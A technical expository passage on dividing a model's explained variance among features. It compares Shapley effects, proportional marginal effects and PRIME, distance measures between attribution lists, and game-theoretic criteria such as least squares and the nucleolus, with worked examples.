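For two features, this rule divides the total in proportion to each feature's value on its own, as the proportional Shapley value also does. With three or more, the two rules can differ, because R uses the values of the intermediate coalitions, while the proportional Shapley value takes its weights only from the values of single features.

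The proportional value also belongs to the Weber set. The probability it gives an order is inversely proportional to the product of the values of the coalitions formed in that order, so orders that start with low-value coalitions receive more weight. In the dual game, a feature "joins" a coalition by leaving the model, so each order describes removing features one at a time from the full set, much as statisticians do when they simplify a regression by backward elimination. Orders in which the first removals lose little value are the most likely, and each feature's share is the average loss when it is removed.

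The proxy example runs into a problem at once. Removing X3 costs nothing, so w(3) = 0, and the recursion would divide by zero. Suppose for a moment that w(3) were 0.01. The other values are w(1) = 0.095, w(2) = 0.5, w(12) = 0.595, w(13) = w(23) = 0.5 and w(123) = 1. The recursion goes:

- R(1) = 0.095, R(2) = 0.5 and R(3) = 0.01
- R(12) = 0.595 / (1/0.095 + 1/0.5) = 0.0475
- R(13) = 0.5 / (1/0.095 + 1/0.01) = 0.00452
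- R(23) = 0.5 / (1/0.5 + 1/0.01) = 0.00490
- R(123) = 1 / (1/0.0475 + 1/0.00452 + 1/0.00490) = 0.00224

X3's share is 0.00224/0.0475, or about 0.047. With w(3) = 0.001 it would be 0.005, and it goes to zero as w(3) does.

Herin and colleagues prove a formula that gives the result directly. The first step is to find the largest coalitions with zero value. A feature that belongs to all of them gets a share of zero. Here the only such coalition is {3}, so X3 gets nothing. The recursion then runs on the other two features with X3 already removed. Removing either X1 or X2 as well lowers the value by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 1, so R(1) = R(2) = 0.5 and R(12) = 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25. X1 and X2 each get 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so PME gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).

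The proportional Shapley value raises the proxy's share from the Shapley value's 0.2025 to 0.224, while PME lowers it to zero. The difference comes from the game, not the formulas. PME applied to v also gives (0.276, 0.5, 0.224), and the proportional Shapley value of w is also (0.5, 0.5, 0). The dividend of the pair {1,3} is negative in v, so the stronger feature, X1, takes more of a loss, whereas in w the dividend is positive and X1 takes more of a gain. X1 also looks much stronger relative to X3 in w, where their values alone are 0.095 and 0, than in v, where they are 0.5 and 0.405.

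PME also changes how credit is divided among features the model does use. Herin and colleagues consider a linear model in which two correlated inputs have different coefficients. Suppose those coefficients are 3 and 1, a third, independent input has coefficient 1, and the correlation approaches 1. Shapley effects then give each correlated input 47 per cent of the variance. PME gives them 85 and 9 per cent, because it divides their joint contribution in proportion to the squared coefficients, 9 to 1. PME's proponents see this sharper separation as a second advantage, useful for deciding which inputs matter most.

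Herin and colleagues' treatment of zeros assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. If X3 were an exact copy of X1, removing either from the full set would leave the value unchanged, while removing both would lower it by 0.5. Both {1} and {3} would then be largest zero-value coalitions, no feature would belong to all of them, and the formula would give (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). For every correlation below 1, including 0.9999, the shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). They therefore jump when the correlation reaches 1, although Herin and colleagues call their formula a continuous extension of the proportional value. With an exact copy, the coalition values contain no information about which of the two features the model uses.

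PME is proposed for use alongside Shapley effects, not as a replacement for them. Together, X3's PME of zero and Shapley effect of 0.2025 indicate that the model does not use X3 but that X3 is associated with an input the model does use.

### The same split in linear regression

Statisticians faced this choice long before machine learning made it common. A linear regression explains a fraction R² of the variance of an outcome, and researchers often want to know how much of that each predictor accounts for. LMG, published by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980, adds the predictors in every possible order and averages the increase in R² that each one brings. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) shows that this average is the Shapley value with R² as the value function. *The many Shapley values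 for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) traces the name "Shapley regression values" to a 2001 paper by Lipovetsky and Conklin.

If two predictors overlap in what they explain, LMG gives each half of the overlap. The best guesses in the proxy example are all linear, so R² equals v for every coalition and LMG is the same as the Shapley effects.

LMG can give a positive share to a predictor whose coefficient is zero, which led Feldman to propose proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) in 2005. PMVD applies the proportional value to the R² lost when predictors are removed, and it gives zero to any predictor with a zero coefficient. PME extends PMVD to nonlinear models.

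| Rule | Game | Fraction a of the −0.405 falling on X1 | Shares of X1, X2, X3 | Regression counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects | v or w | 0.5 | (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025) | LMG |
| Asymmetric, X1 causes X3 | v | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | |
| Asymmetric, X3 causes X1 | v | 1 | (0.095, 0.5, 0.405) | |
| Proportional Shapley value | v | 0.552 | (0.276, 0.5, 0.224) | |
| PME | w | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | PMVD |

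(The asymmetric rows put causes before effects.) Statisticians kept both LMG and PMVD for regression, and sensitivity analysts now have the same two options under different names.

### PRIME and noisy data

PME assumes that the analyst can evaluate a deterministic model and obtain exact coalition values. Most statisticians instead have a table of observations with noisy outputs. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) adapts PME to this setting. Its method, PRIME, first selects the features that seem to matter, then computes PME for those and gives every other feature a share of zero.

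Noise would undo the main advantage of PME if it were counted in the total effects. Suppose we observe X1 + X2 plus independent noise with variance 0.5, so the total variance is 2.5. A naive total effect is the variance left over when we predict the output without a given feature. For X3, the proxy, this is 0.5, or 20 per cent of the total, and all of it is noise. If every coalition's loss includes the noise, the PME recursion gives (0.334, 0.431, 0.235), so X3 receives more than its Shapley effect in the noise-free example.

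PRIME therefore estimates the noise as the variance left over after predicting from all the selected features, and subtracts it from the leftover variance of every smaller set. In the example, this removes exactly 0.5 each time and restores (0.5, 0.5, 0). With real data the estimates will be somewhat off, so PRIME sets negative results to zero and then adjusts the losses as little as possible so that the estimated loss never falls as more features are removed.

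Subtraction alone is not enough, because an estimated loss for an unused feature will rarely be exactly zero. As the recursion above showed, a total effect of 0.01 instead of zero gives the proxy almost 5 per cent of the variance. The selection step deals with this in two passes:

1. The forward pass starts from a short list that a linear regression suggests. It then adds the feature that raises the explained variance most, provided that the increase exceeds a margin for sampling error, and repeats this until no feature passes.
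2. The backward pass removes features whose loss does not exceed the margin, recalculating after each removal.

Both passes need an estimate of how much variance a set of features leaves unexplained. An earlier selection method by Huang and Joseph measures how much the outputs of each observation's nearest neighbours vary. This overstates the unexplained variance if the function slopes within the neighbourhood. Cho and Joseph instead fit a small linear regression to the neighbours and measure the variation around it. For the curve u + u² and neighbours spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope and curvature add 0.089 to Huang and Joseph's estimate but only 0.006 to Cho and Joseph's.

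Selection also reduces computation. PME needs a value for every coalition, and 100 features form 2^100 coalitions. If the selection step keeps five features, PRIME needs only 32 values.

In the proxy example, the proportional rule isn't necessary once the unused feature is gone. Dropping X3 and computing Shapley effects for X1 and X2 also gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and Huang and Joseph had already proposed this combination in 2025. The two approaches give different results when the model uses a feature very slightly. Cho and Joseph change the model to X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3 and keep the correlation at 0.9. A perfect selection step would retain X3, since the model uses it. Its Shapley effect is then 0.2028, while its PME is 0.0000005. Cho and Joseph want an allocation that changes gradually as a coefficient goes to zero, so that a borderline selection decision has little effect on the shares. Selection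 followed by Shapley effects can't provide this, because X3's share drops from about 0.2 to zero when the selection step excludes it.

PRIME assumes there is a single smallest set of features that predicts the average output as well as all the features together. Exact copies violate this assumption, as they did for PME. Cho and Joseph prove that if the assumption holds and the coalition values are exact, keeping unnecessary features does not change the allocation. Omitting a feature that matters does change it. If the selection step missed X2 in the proxy example, PRIME would treat X2's variance as noise and assign all the remaining explained variance to X1, and the shares would still add up to one.

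## Measuring how far apart two allocations are

For the proxy example, Shapley effects give (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025) and PME gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Many formulas can be used to judge whether this difference is large or small, and most compare either the sizes of the shares or the resulting rankings of the features.

Three made-up allocations show how comparing shares and comparing rankings can give conflicting answers. Let A = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), B = (0.36, 0.38, 0.26) and C = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). B changes no share of A by more than 0.04, but it ranks the second feature above the first. C moves 30 per cent of the total to the first feature but keeps the same ranking as A.

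### Comparing the sizes of the shares

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares:

L1(s, t) = Σ |s_j − t_j|.

The L1 distance is 0.08 from A to B and 0.60 from A to C. If two allocations divide the same total, some features gain exactly what the others lose, so half the L1 distance is the amount that moves between features. Shapley effects and PME are 0.405 apart, so 0.2025 of the variance moves between X3 and X1. The L1 distance does not depend on which features are involved, so moving 0.2 to a feature that the model never uses counts the same as moving 0.2 between two features that it does use.

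The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, so one large change can count for more than many small ones. Suppose a model has 20 features. Moving 0.1 from one feature to another gives an L1 distance of 0.20 and an L2 distance of 0.14. Raising ten features by 0.015 each and lowering the other ten by 0.015 each gives an L1 distance of 0.30 and an L2 distance of 0.07. The second change is therefore larger than the first in L1 but smaller in L2.

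Cosine distance treats the two lists as arrows and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring the arrows' lengths. This does no harm if both allocations divide the same non-zero total, because lists with the same total and the same proportions are identical. But it can conceal that two analysts divided different quantities. For example, (2, 3) and (1.8, 2.7) have a cosine distance of zero, although the first divides 5 units and the second 4.5. Cosine distance is also undefined for the admissions applicant described earlier, whose shares were both zero.

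Shares of variance that are non-negative and sum to one look like probabilities, so an analyst can also borrow measures from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from s to t is

D(s, t) = Σ s_j · ln(s_j / t_j).

The divergence compares shares by their ratios, and its two directions give different numbers. From PME to Shapley effects it is 0.26. From Shapley effects to PME it is infinite, because the formula divides by PME's share for X3, which is exactly zero by design. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't help much, since the result then depends on the number chosen. It is about 1.4 for a share of 0.0001 and 3.3 for 0.00000001.

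The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each list with the average of the two. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and here it is 0.083. Neither divergence works with negative shares, which are common in allocations of a single prediction.

### Comparing the order of the features

Many readers use an allocation only to see which features rank highest. Kendall's tau distance suits this use because it is the number of pairs of features that two allocations rank in opposite orders. A and B disagree on one of the three pairs, and A and C disagree on none. The distance ignores the gaps between shares, and a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top.

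*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted form of this distance to group the explanations of many predictions into a few typical patterns. The method first drops the signs and rescales the shares to sum to one. Each reversed pair is then weighted by the product of both features' shares in both lists, so for A and B the distance is 0.40 · 0.36 · 0.35 · 0.38 = 0.019. The paper also proposes a weighted Spearman distance, which uses squared differences in rank and takes less time to compute.

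Dropping the signs can make different allocations identical. The credit example in the first section divided an applicant's 40-point shortfall into (25, 20, −5), with age last. The allocation (20, 16, 4) also sums to 40. After the rescaling, both become (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), although age helped the applicant in the first and hurt them in the second.

The weighted Kendall distance is not a proper metric, although Ibrahim and colleagues state that it is. It would be one for rankings without ties if the weights were fixed in advance, but here the weights change with the pair of lists being compared. A metric must give different objects a positive distance, and the distance between A and C is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this because they take the same order to mean the same importance. A metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two lists can't exceed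 the sum of their distances to a third. The lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.008 apart, yet both are at distance zero from (1, 0).

Zero weights also cause trouble in the proxy example. The allocations (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.095, 0.5, 0.405) are the two ends of the segment that the Weber and Harsanyi rules allow, and their L1 distance is 0.81. But if tied features share a rank, their weighted Kendall distance is zero, because the only reversed pair is X1 and X3, and that pair's weight has X3's zero share in the first allocation as a factor.

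Other measures compare only the top-ranked features. Top-k Jaccard distance takes the k features with the largest absolute shares in each allocation, divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one, and subtracts the result from one. It ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. A, B and C have the same top two features, so every distance among them is zero for k = 2. For k = 1, the distance between A and B is one, the maximum.

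Rank-biased overlap uses every depth. It finds the fraction of features that two rankings share among their first one, first two, first three and so on, and averages these fractions with weights that decline down the list. One common version is

S = (1 − p) · Σ p^(ℓ−1) · (overlap at depth ℓ) + p^d,

where d is the number of features and p = 1 − 1/d. The overlaps for A and B are 0, 1 and 1, which gives S = 0.667 and a distance of 0.333. For A and C the distance is zero.

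Sign agreement is a stricter form of top-k overlap. It counts a shared top feature only if the feature's share has the same sign in both allocations, so it distinguishes features that raised a prediction from features that lowered it. It ignores the size of the shares, and it adds nothing to top-k overlap for shares of variance, which are usually non-negative.

All the rank measures need a convention for ties. PME ties X1 and X2 at 0.5, while Shapley effects put X2 first. Both have the same top two features, but the leading feature changes from X2 to X1 if a program breaks ties by taking the first feature in the list, and stays the same if it takes the last. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, also treat near-ties as ties. They group features whose scores differ by no more than 1% of the range of scores,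 and give each feature in a group the group's average rank.

| Measure | A to B | A to C | Shapley effects to PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| L2 | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.286 |
| Cosine distance | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.085 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.004 | 0.201 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| Kendall's tau, reversed pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 (tied features share a rank) |
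| Weighted Kendall | 0.019 | 0 | 0 (tied features share a rank) |
| Top-1 Jaccard | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the tie rule |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − rank-biased overlap | 0.333 | 0 | 0 or 0.333, depending on the tie rule |

B is nearer to A on the first five measures, C is nearer on four of the rank measures, and top-2 Jaccard puts them at the same distance. A report that two methods "agree" or are "stable" is not very informative unless it gives the formula. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed mathematical definitions of the properties of explanations and found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

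### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) made the measurement of these differences a research topic. It defined disagreement between explanations using interviews with data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they had met the problem in their daily work. In the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) report that leading explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners often resolve the disagreement with ad hoc heuristics. Their measures, which include the overlap of the top features, can show that two explanations conflict. The study called for principled evaluation metrics, which did not yet exist, to decide which explanation to rely on.

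A year later, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested whether the choice of measure affects conclusions about real models. They trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on a collection of news articles, varying only the random starting weights within each dataset. They kept the networks within five percentage points of the best accuracy and applied five explanation methods to them. They compared the explanations using Euclidean distance, with and without signs, and disagreement about the top k features, with and without a sign check.

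In most cases, one type of measure gave much larger differences between the models than the other, but which type did so varied with the dataset and the explanation method. The choice of measure also affected which methods appeared similar. Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar for each network. One pair was plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and integrated gradients, which add up such responses along a path from a baseline. This pair was the second most similar by Euclidean distance for every network on all three tabular datasets, but the least similar by top-k disagreement for at least half of the networks on two of those datasets.

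Euclidean distance also ranked the pairs more consistently. On the breast cancer data, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.94 by Euclidean distance and 0.66 by top-k disagreement. Euclidean distance isn't necessarily more trustworthy, though, because it may partly reflect the scale of each method's scores. The five methods don't all divide the same total, and gradient scores are small by construction in this experiment. Such differences in scale could make the rankings consistent, but we would learn little about the explanations from that consistency.

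Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared sizes and rankings separately, using four methods on eight prediction tasks over databases of linked tables, with 21 to 140 columns to score. To compare two top-k rankings, they gave every feature outside a list's top k the average of the remaining ranks, then added up the differences in rank between the lists. They divided this sum by the largest sum that two lists with no common features could produce, and subtracted the result from one to get a similarity. Most methods agreed closely on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, but much less on classification tasks. Some clearly different explanations scored about the same on fidelity, the usual test of whether the top features are enough to preserve the prediction.

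They report that agreement on regression grows as k increases, but part of that growth comes from the formula. When k covers all N features, the divisor is N², and the rank differences between two unrelated rankings without ties sum to (N² − 1)/3 on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.67. When k is small, two unrelated top-k lists rarely overlap, so their similarity is close to zero. A similarity of 0.7 may therefore be well above chance at k = 7 but close to chance at k = 140.

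### Disagreement between runs of one method

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing each distance with what a random model would produce. SHAP is a widely used family of programs that estimate Shapley values for single predictions. These programs fill in missing features from a sample of background rows, so drawing a new sample can change the shares.

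In one of their cases, a neural network classified a loan applicant as a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. One run of SHAP gave credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same network and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, credit amount's share ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth.

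Hwang and colleagues' main experiment covers four tabular datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They explained each test case five times, redrawing 100 background rows each time, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. They measured L2 distance, top-3 Jaccard distance and rank-biased overlap. In separate runs they kept the background setting fixed and retrained the model with a different random seed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

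For L2, the random reference spreads a total of T = 0.4 over the features at random, around a profile in which r leading features hold a fraction ρ of it. The average squared distance between two such draws is

2T²/(κ + 1) · (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)),

where κ controls how closely the draws follow the profile. Hwang and colleagues try a range of values for ρ and κ and use the smallest resulting distance as the threshold. For rankings, they start from one order and randomly perturb it twice, making each additional reversed pair less likely by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold is again the smallest average distance over the settings they tried.

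For the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs above the L2 threshold | Pairs above the top-3 threshold | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

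The L2 figures round to zero for every dataset and model, yet on Give Me Some Credit the top feature differed between two runs in more than 40% of comparisons. An analyst who checked only L2 would miss this instability. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many shares are small and close together, so a slight change can reorder them. Explanations of confident predictions also varied, and on this dataset they sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

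The contrast between the columns is partly due to the thresholds. With ten features, the formula gives an L2 threshold of about 0.125. Reaching it by moving credit from one feature to another takes a shift of 0.088, or 22 per cent of the assumed total. The top-3 thresholds are much easier to exceed. Top-3 Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the thresholds are below 0.5, so replacing one feature in the top three is enough. The table shows that the leading features can change while the L2 distance stays far below its threshold, which matters to anyone who acts on the top of the list. Because the thresholds are not equally demanding, the table doesn't show that L2 misses changes that are equally large by some common standard.

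Much of this variation would disappear with more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three sets from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero. More computation would not reduce the 0.405 gap between Shapley effects and PME, because it comes from exact calculations.

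### Two results or two rules

The distance of 0.405 is between two lists of shares for one value function. The distance between two rules also depends on which value functions we consider and how much weight we give each one.

In the proxy example with a general correlation ρ, Shapley effects and PME are ρ²/2 apart in L1. The distance is zero when the inputs are independent, and it averages 0.17 if ρ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average distance therefore depends on the choice of correlations. Experimenters make a similar choice when they pick datasets and models, which may be why Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found the same methods close together on regression tasks and further apart on classification tasks.

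Two rules can have a distance of zero on one family of models and still differ on another. In the proxy example, PME and the asymmetric rule that puts X1 before X3 give the same shares at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1. They differ on the previous section's linear model, which has coefficients 3 and 1 on two almost perfectly correlated inputs. PME gives those inputs 85 and 9 per cent, while the asymmetric rule, with the stronger input first, gives them 94 and 0 per cent. The L1 distance between the two allocations is 0.19.

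Two rules can assign different probabilities to the orders of joining and still give identical shares, so a difference in probabilities doesn't show that the allocations differ. Suppose a rule gives half the probability to the order 1, 2, 3 and half to 3, 2, 1. X3 then joins before X1 half the time, as it does under the Shapley value, so both rules give the same shares for the proxy example. They give different shares when the output is the product of three independent inputs with mean zero. In that model the last feature to join receives all the variance, so the Shapley value gives each feature a third, while the two-order rule gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) because X2 is never last.

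With four features, two rules can assign different probabilities to the orders and still give the same shares for every value function. For example, one rule uses the orders (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3) with equal probability, and the other uses (1, 2, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 4) with equal probability. Both add features 1 and 2 before 3 and 4, and each feature joins the same coalitions with the same probabilities under either rule. The rules have no order in common, so a distance between their probabilities would be as large as possible even though they always produce the same allocation.

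### Why a distance can't say which allocation is better

The L1 distance between Shapley effects and PME is the same in both directions, so it can't show which allocation is better. To judge that, an analyst needs a target, which depends on the objective, and can then treat each allocation's distance from the target as its error.

If an unused feature should receive nothing, the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Shapley effects are 0.405 away from it, and the proportional Shapley value (0.276, 0.5, 0.224) is 0.448 away. If instead X3 causes X1 and the analyst wants to credit root causes, the target is (0.095, 0.5, 0.405). Shapley effects are again 0.405 away, but the proportional Shapley value is only 0.362 away, so it becomes the better of the two even though the distance between the two allocations hasn't changed.

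Researchers would have to choose a distance even if they knew the correct allocation. If A were correct, B would have the smaller error in L1, and C the smaller error in Kendall's tau. Researchers usually don't know the correct allocation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that attributions have no baseline truth, so they test their method on artificial data, against simpler models and in user studies.

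Hwang and colleagues instead use as their reference the shares that SHAP produces with the whole training set as background. One popular shortcut replaces that background with a few representative points found by K-means clustering. Its results hardly changed between runs, so it looks like the best option when judged by that distance. Yet on Give Me Some Credit, its top three features differed from the reference in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. For decision trees, they differed in 89 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when the background was randomly drawn rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this gap an error, because the compressed background defines a different value function. It is an error only if the analyst wants the value function defined by the full training set.

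Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, rank methods by stability. They run each method 50 times on the same case and record how much the score distributions of different features overlap. They measure stability as the number of leading features whose distributions are all sufficiently separate. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. They also prove that a perfectly accurate method whose randomness vanishes would reach the maximum separation. However, maximum separation doesn't imply accuracy, because a program that ignored the model and returned (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) every time would also reach it. Conti and colleagues therefore offer stability as a complementary criterion and don't claim that it identifies the best method.

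## Ranking allocations by a stated objective

An objective gives each allocation a score calculated from its shares and the coalition values, whereas a distance only compares two allocations with each other. An analyst can therefore score all the efficient allocations and choose the best. Cooperative game theorists have proposed several objectives, and which allocation is best often depends on the objective used.

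A small logical model can separate them. Let f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), with binary inputs. We explain the output at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0, 0), and set every feature outside a coalition to 0. The coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} then have value 1 and all others have value 0, so there is 1 unit to divide. The dividends are 1 for {1,2}, 1 for {1,3} and −1 for {1,2,3}, so the Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

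### Least squares

Someone who has only the shares can predict a coalition's value by adding up its members' shares. Call that sum s(A). The least-squares objective measures how wrong these predictions are:

Σ α(A) · (v(A) − s(A))², summed over all coalitions A,

where the analyst chooses the weights α(A), and a lower score is better.

If every coalition has a weight of 1, the Shapley value scores 2/3, the lowest possible score for an efficient allocation. The allocation (1, 0, 0) scores 1 because it predicts every coalition correctly except {1}, which it puts at 1 instead of 0. The equal split also scores 1. Even the best allocation fits poorly, since a total squared error of 2/3 over six coalitions means a typical error of 1/3.

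The best allocation depends on the weights. If only pairs count, it is (1, 0, 0), which predicts the values of all three pairs exactly. If only single features count, it is the equal split, which comes closest to their values of 0. If each pair has weight t and each single feature has weight 1 − t, the best allocation gives x1 a share of (1 + 2t)/3, which ranges from 1/3 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1.

Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley value is the optimum for one set of weights, a result described in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016). The weight of a coalition with k of the d features is one divided by the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from d − 2. With three features, every coalition of one or two features has weight 1, so equal weights give the Shapley value for any model. With four features, the weights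 are 1 for single features, 1/2 for pairs and 1 for triples.

The two sets of weights give different shares for f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4). The Shapley value gives x1 a share of 0.75, while equal weights give it 0.8125. (Faigle and Grabisch print the Shapley weights upside down, as 1, 2 and 1, which would give x1 a share of 0.875. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, have the right proportions.)

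SHAP programs use this fit as a computational shortcut. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that Lundberg and Lee estimated Shapley values by a regression with these weights. The weights are hard to defend as a description of what anyone wants to predict, because with ten features, a coalition of five gets one seventieth the weight of a single feature.

### The nucleolus

The excess of a coalition A is its value v(A) minus the sum of its members' shares, s(A). Game theorists also call this a complaint, because a group could object to receiving less than it could earn on its own. The nucleolus, which Schmeidler defined in 1969, is the allocation that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

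In the logical model, the values of {3} and {1,2} add up to 1, and so do their shares in any efficient allocation. Their complaints therefore sum to zero, so the larger one can't be negative, and it is zero only if s3 = 0. The same argument for {2} and {1,3} gives s2 = 0, so the nucleolus is (1, 0, 0). The largest complaint is 1/6 under the Shapley value and 1/3 under the equal split.

This example needs its three-way dividend. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value whenever all dividends of three or more features are zero. In such a game, the Shapley value gives every coalition the same complaint as the group of features outside it. Raising the shares of one group would lower those of the other and make its complaint larger. (They use the version of the nucleolus that allows negative shares, as this section does throughout.)

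The proxy example has no dividends beyond pairs, so its nucleolus is the Shapley allocation. X3 has one of the largest complaints, 0.2025, and the nucleolus gives that complaint full weight even though the model never uses X3.

### Lorenz dominance and entropy

Economists use Lorenz dominance to compare how equally two populations share their income. For allocations, the test compares the smallest shares, then the sums of the two smallest, and so on. One allocation dominates another if none of its sums is smaller and at least one is larger. The first two sums are 1/3 and 2/3 for the equal split, 1/6 and 1/3 for the Shapley value, and 0 and 0 for the nucleolus, so the equal split dominates the Shapley value, which dominates the nucleolus.

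Lorenz dominance does not rank every pair. The smallest share and the sum of the two smallest are 0.1 and 0.55 for (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and 0.2 and 0.4 for (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so neither allocation dominates. The equal split dominates every other efficient allocation for any model, so without a further constraint the coalition values don't affect the result. If we allow only allocations that leave no coalition with a positive complaint, (1, 0, 0) is the only candidate. If we allow everything in the Weber set, the equal split ranks first again, because an average over orders can produce it.

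The entropy objective scores an allocation by the highest entropy of any distribution over joining orders that produces it. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p·ln p, is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. The Shapley value comes from the uniform distribution over all six orders and scores ln 6, or 1.79. The allocation (1, 0, 0) requires that x1 never join first, which leaves four orders and a score of ln 4, or 1.39. The equal split requires x1 to join first two thirds of the time and scores 1.56.

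The Shapley value ranks first for every model, so the objective measures how little the analyst assumes about the order rather than how well the shares describe the model. Il Idrissi and colleagues state that only the uniform distribution yields the Shapley value. This is false for four or more features, for the reason given in the previous section, but the error doesn't affect the ranking.

| Allocation | Squared error, equal weights | Largest complaint | Smallest share, sum of two smallest | Highest entropy |
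|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17, 0.33 | 1.79 |
| Nucleolus (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.39 |
| Equal split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 1.56 |

All three allocations are defensible descriptions of the model if the reader knows what each one describes. (1, 0, 0) lists how much the output falls when each feature alone is set to 0. That is accurate, but it leaves out that setting both x2 and x3 to 0 also switches the output off. The Shapley value gives the proportion of orders in which each feature switches the output on, which is four out of six for x1 and one out of six for each of the others. The equal split depends only on the output rising by 1 and the model having three features, so it would be the same for x1 AND x2 AND x3.

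### Features do not bargain

Game theorists use this table of values to describe a market in which one person owns a left glove, two people each own a right glove, and only a pair can be sold. The nucleolus gives everything to the owner of the left glove because the other two can undercut each other until the price of a right glove reaches zero. If those two formed a cartel, the nucleolus would give the cartel half.

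The inputs x2 and x3 can do neither, but the analyst can decide whether to treat them as one feature or two. If the analyst merges them into one feature, "x2 or x3", the nucleolus, the Shapley value and the equal split are all (1/2, 1/2). The allocations in the table therefore differ only because the analyst listed the two inputs separately.

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) argues for the least core, the set of allocations that make the largest complaint as small as possible, both in general and for explaining models. One reason it gives is that other allocations give agents an incentive to regroup and share the gains. Another is evidence that the core, the set of allocations that leave no positive complaint, predicts how people divide payments better than the Shapley value does. Neither reason applies to features, because columns of data don't regroup or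 divide payments.

Without bargaining, it is also harder to choose between adding and removing features. Workers who leave a firm together get what they can earn on their own, so v is the natural table for them. For features, an analyst could equally well use the dual game, which counts losses from removal. In the dual of the logical model, {1} and {2,3} both have the value 1, since removing either switches the output off. Their shares must sum to 1, so giving each half makes the larger shortfall as small as possible. The nucleolus therefore becomes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), while the Shapley value does not change.

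A complaint can be read as a prediction error, without any reference to bargaining. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing from the least core amounts to fitting an additive function to the coalition values while limiting the worst error. On this reading, least squares controls the average error, while the nucleolus controls the worst underestimate. Someone might reasonably prefer the nucleolus, but only if the coalition with the worst underestimate is one that matters.

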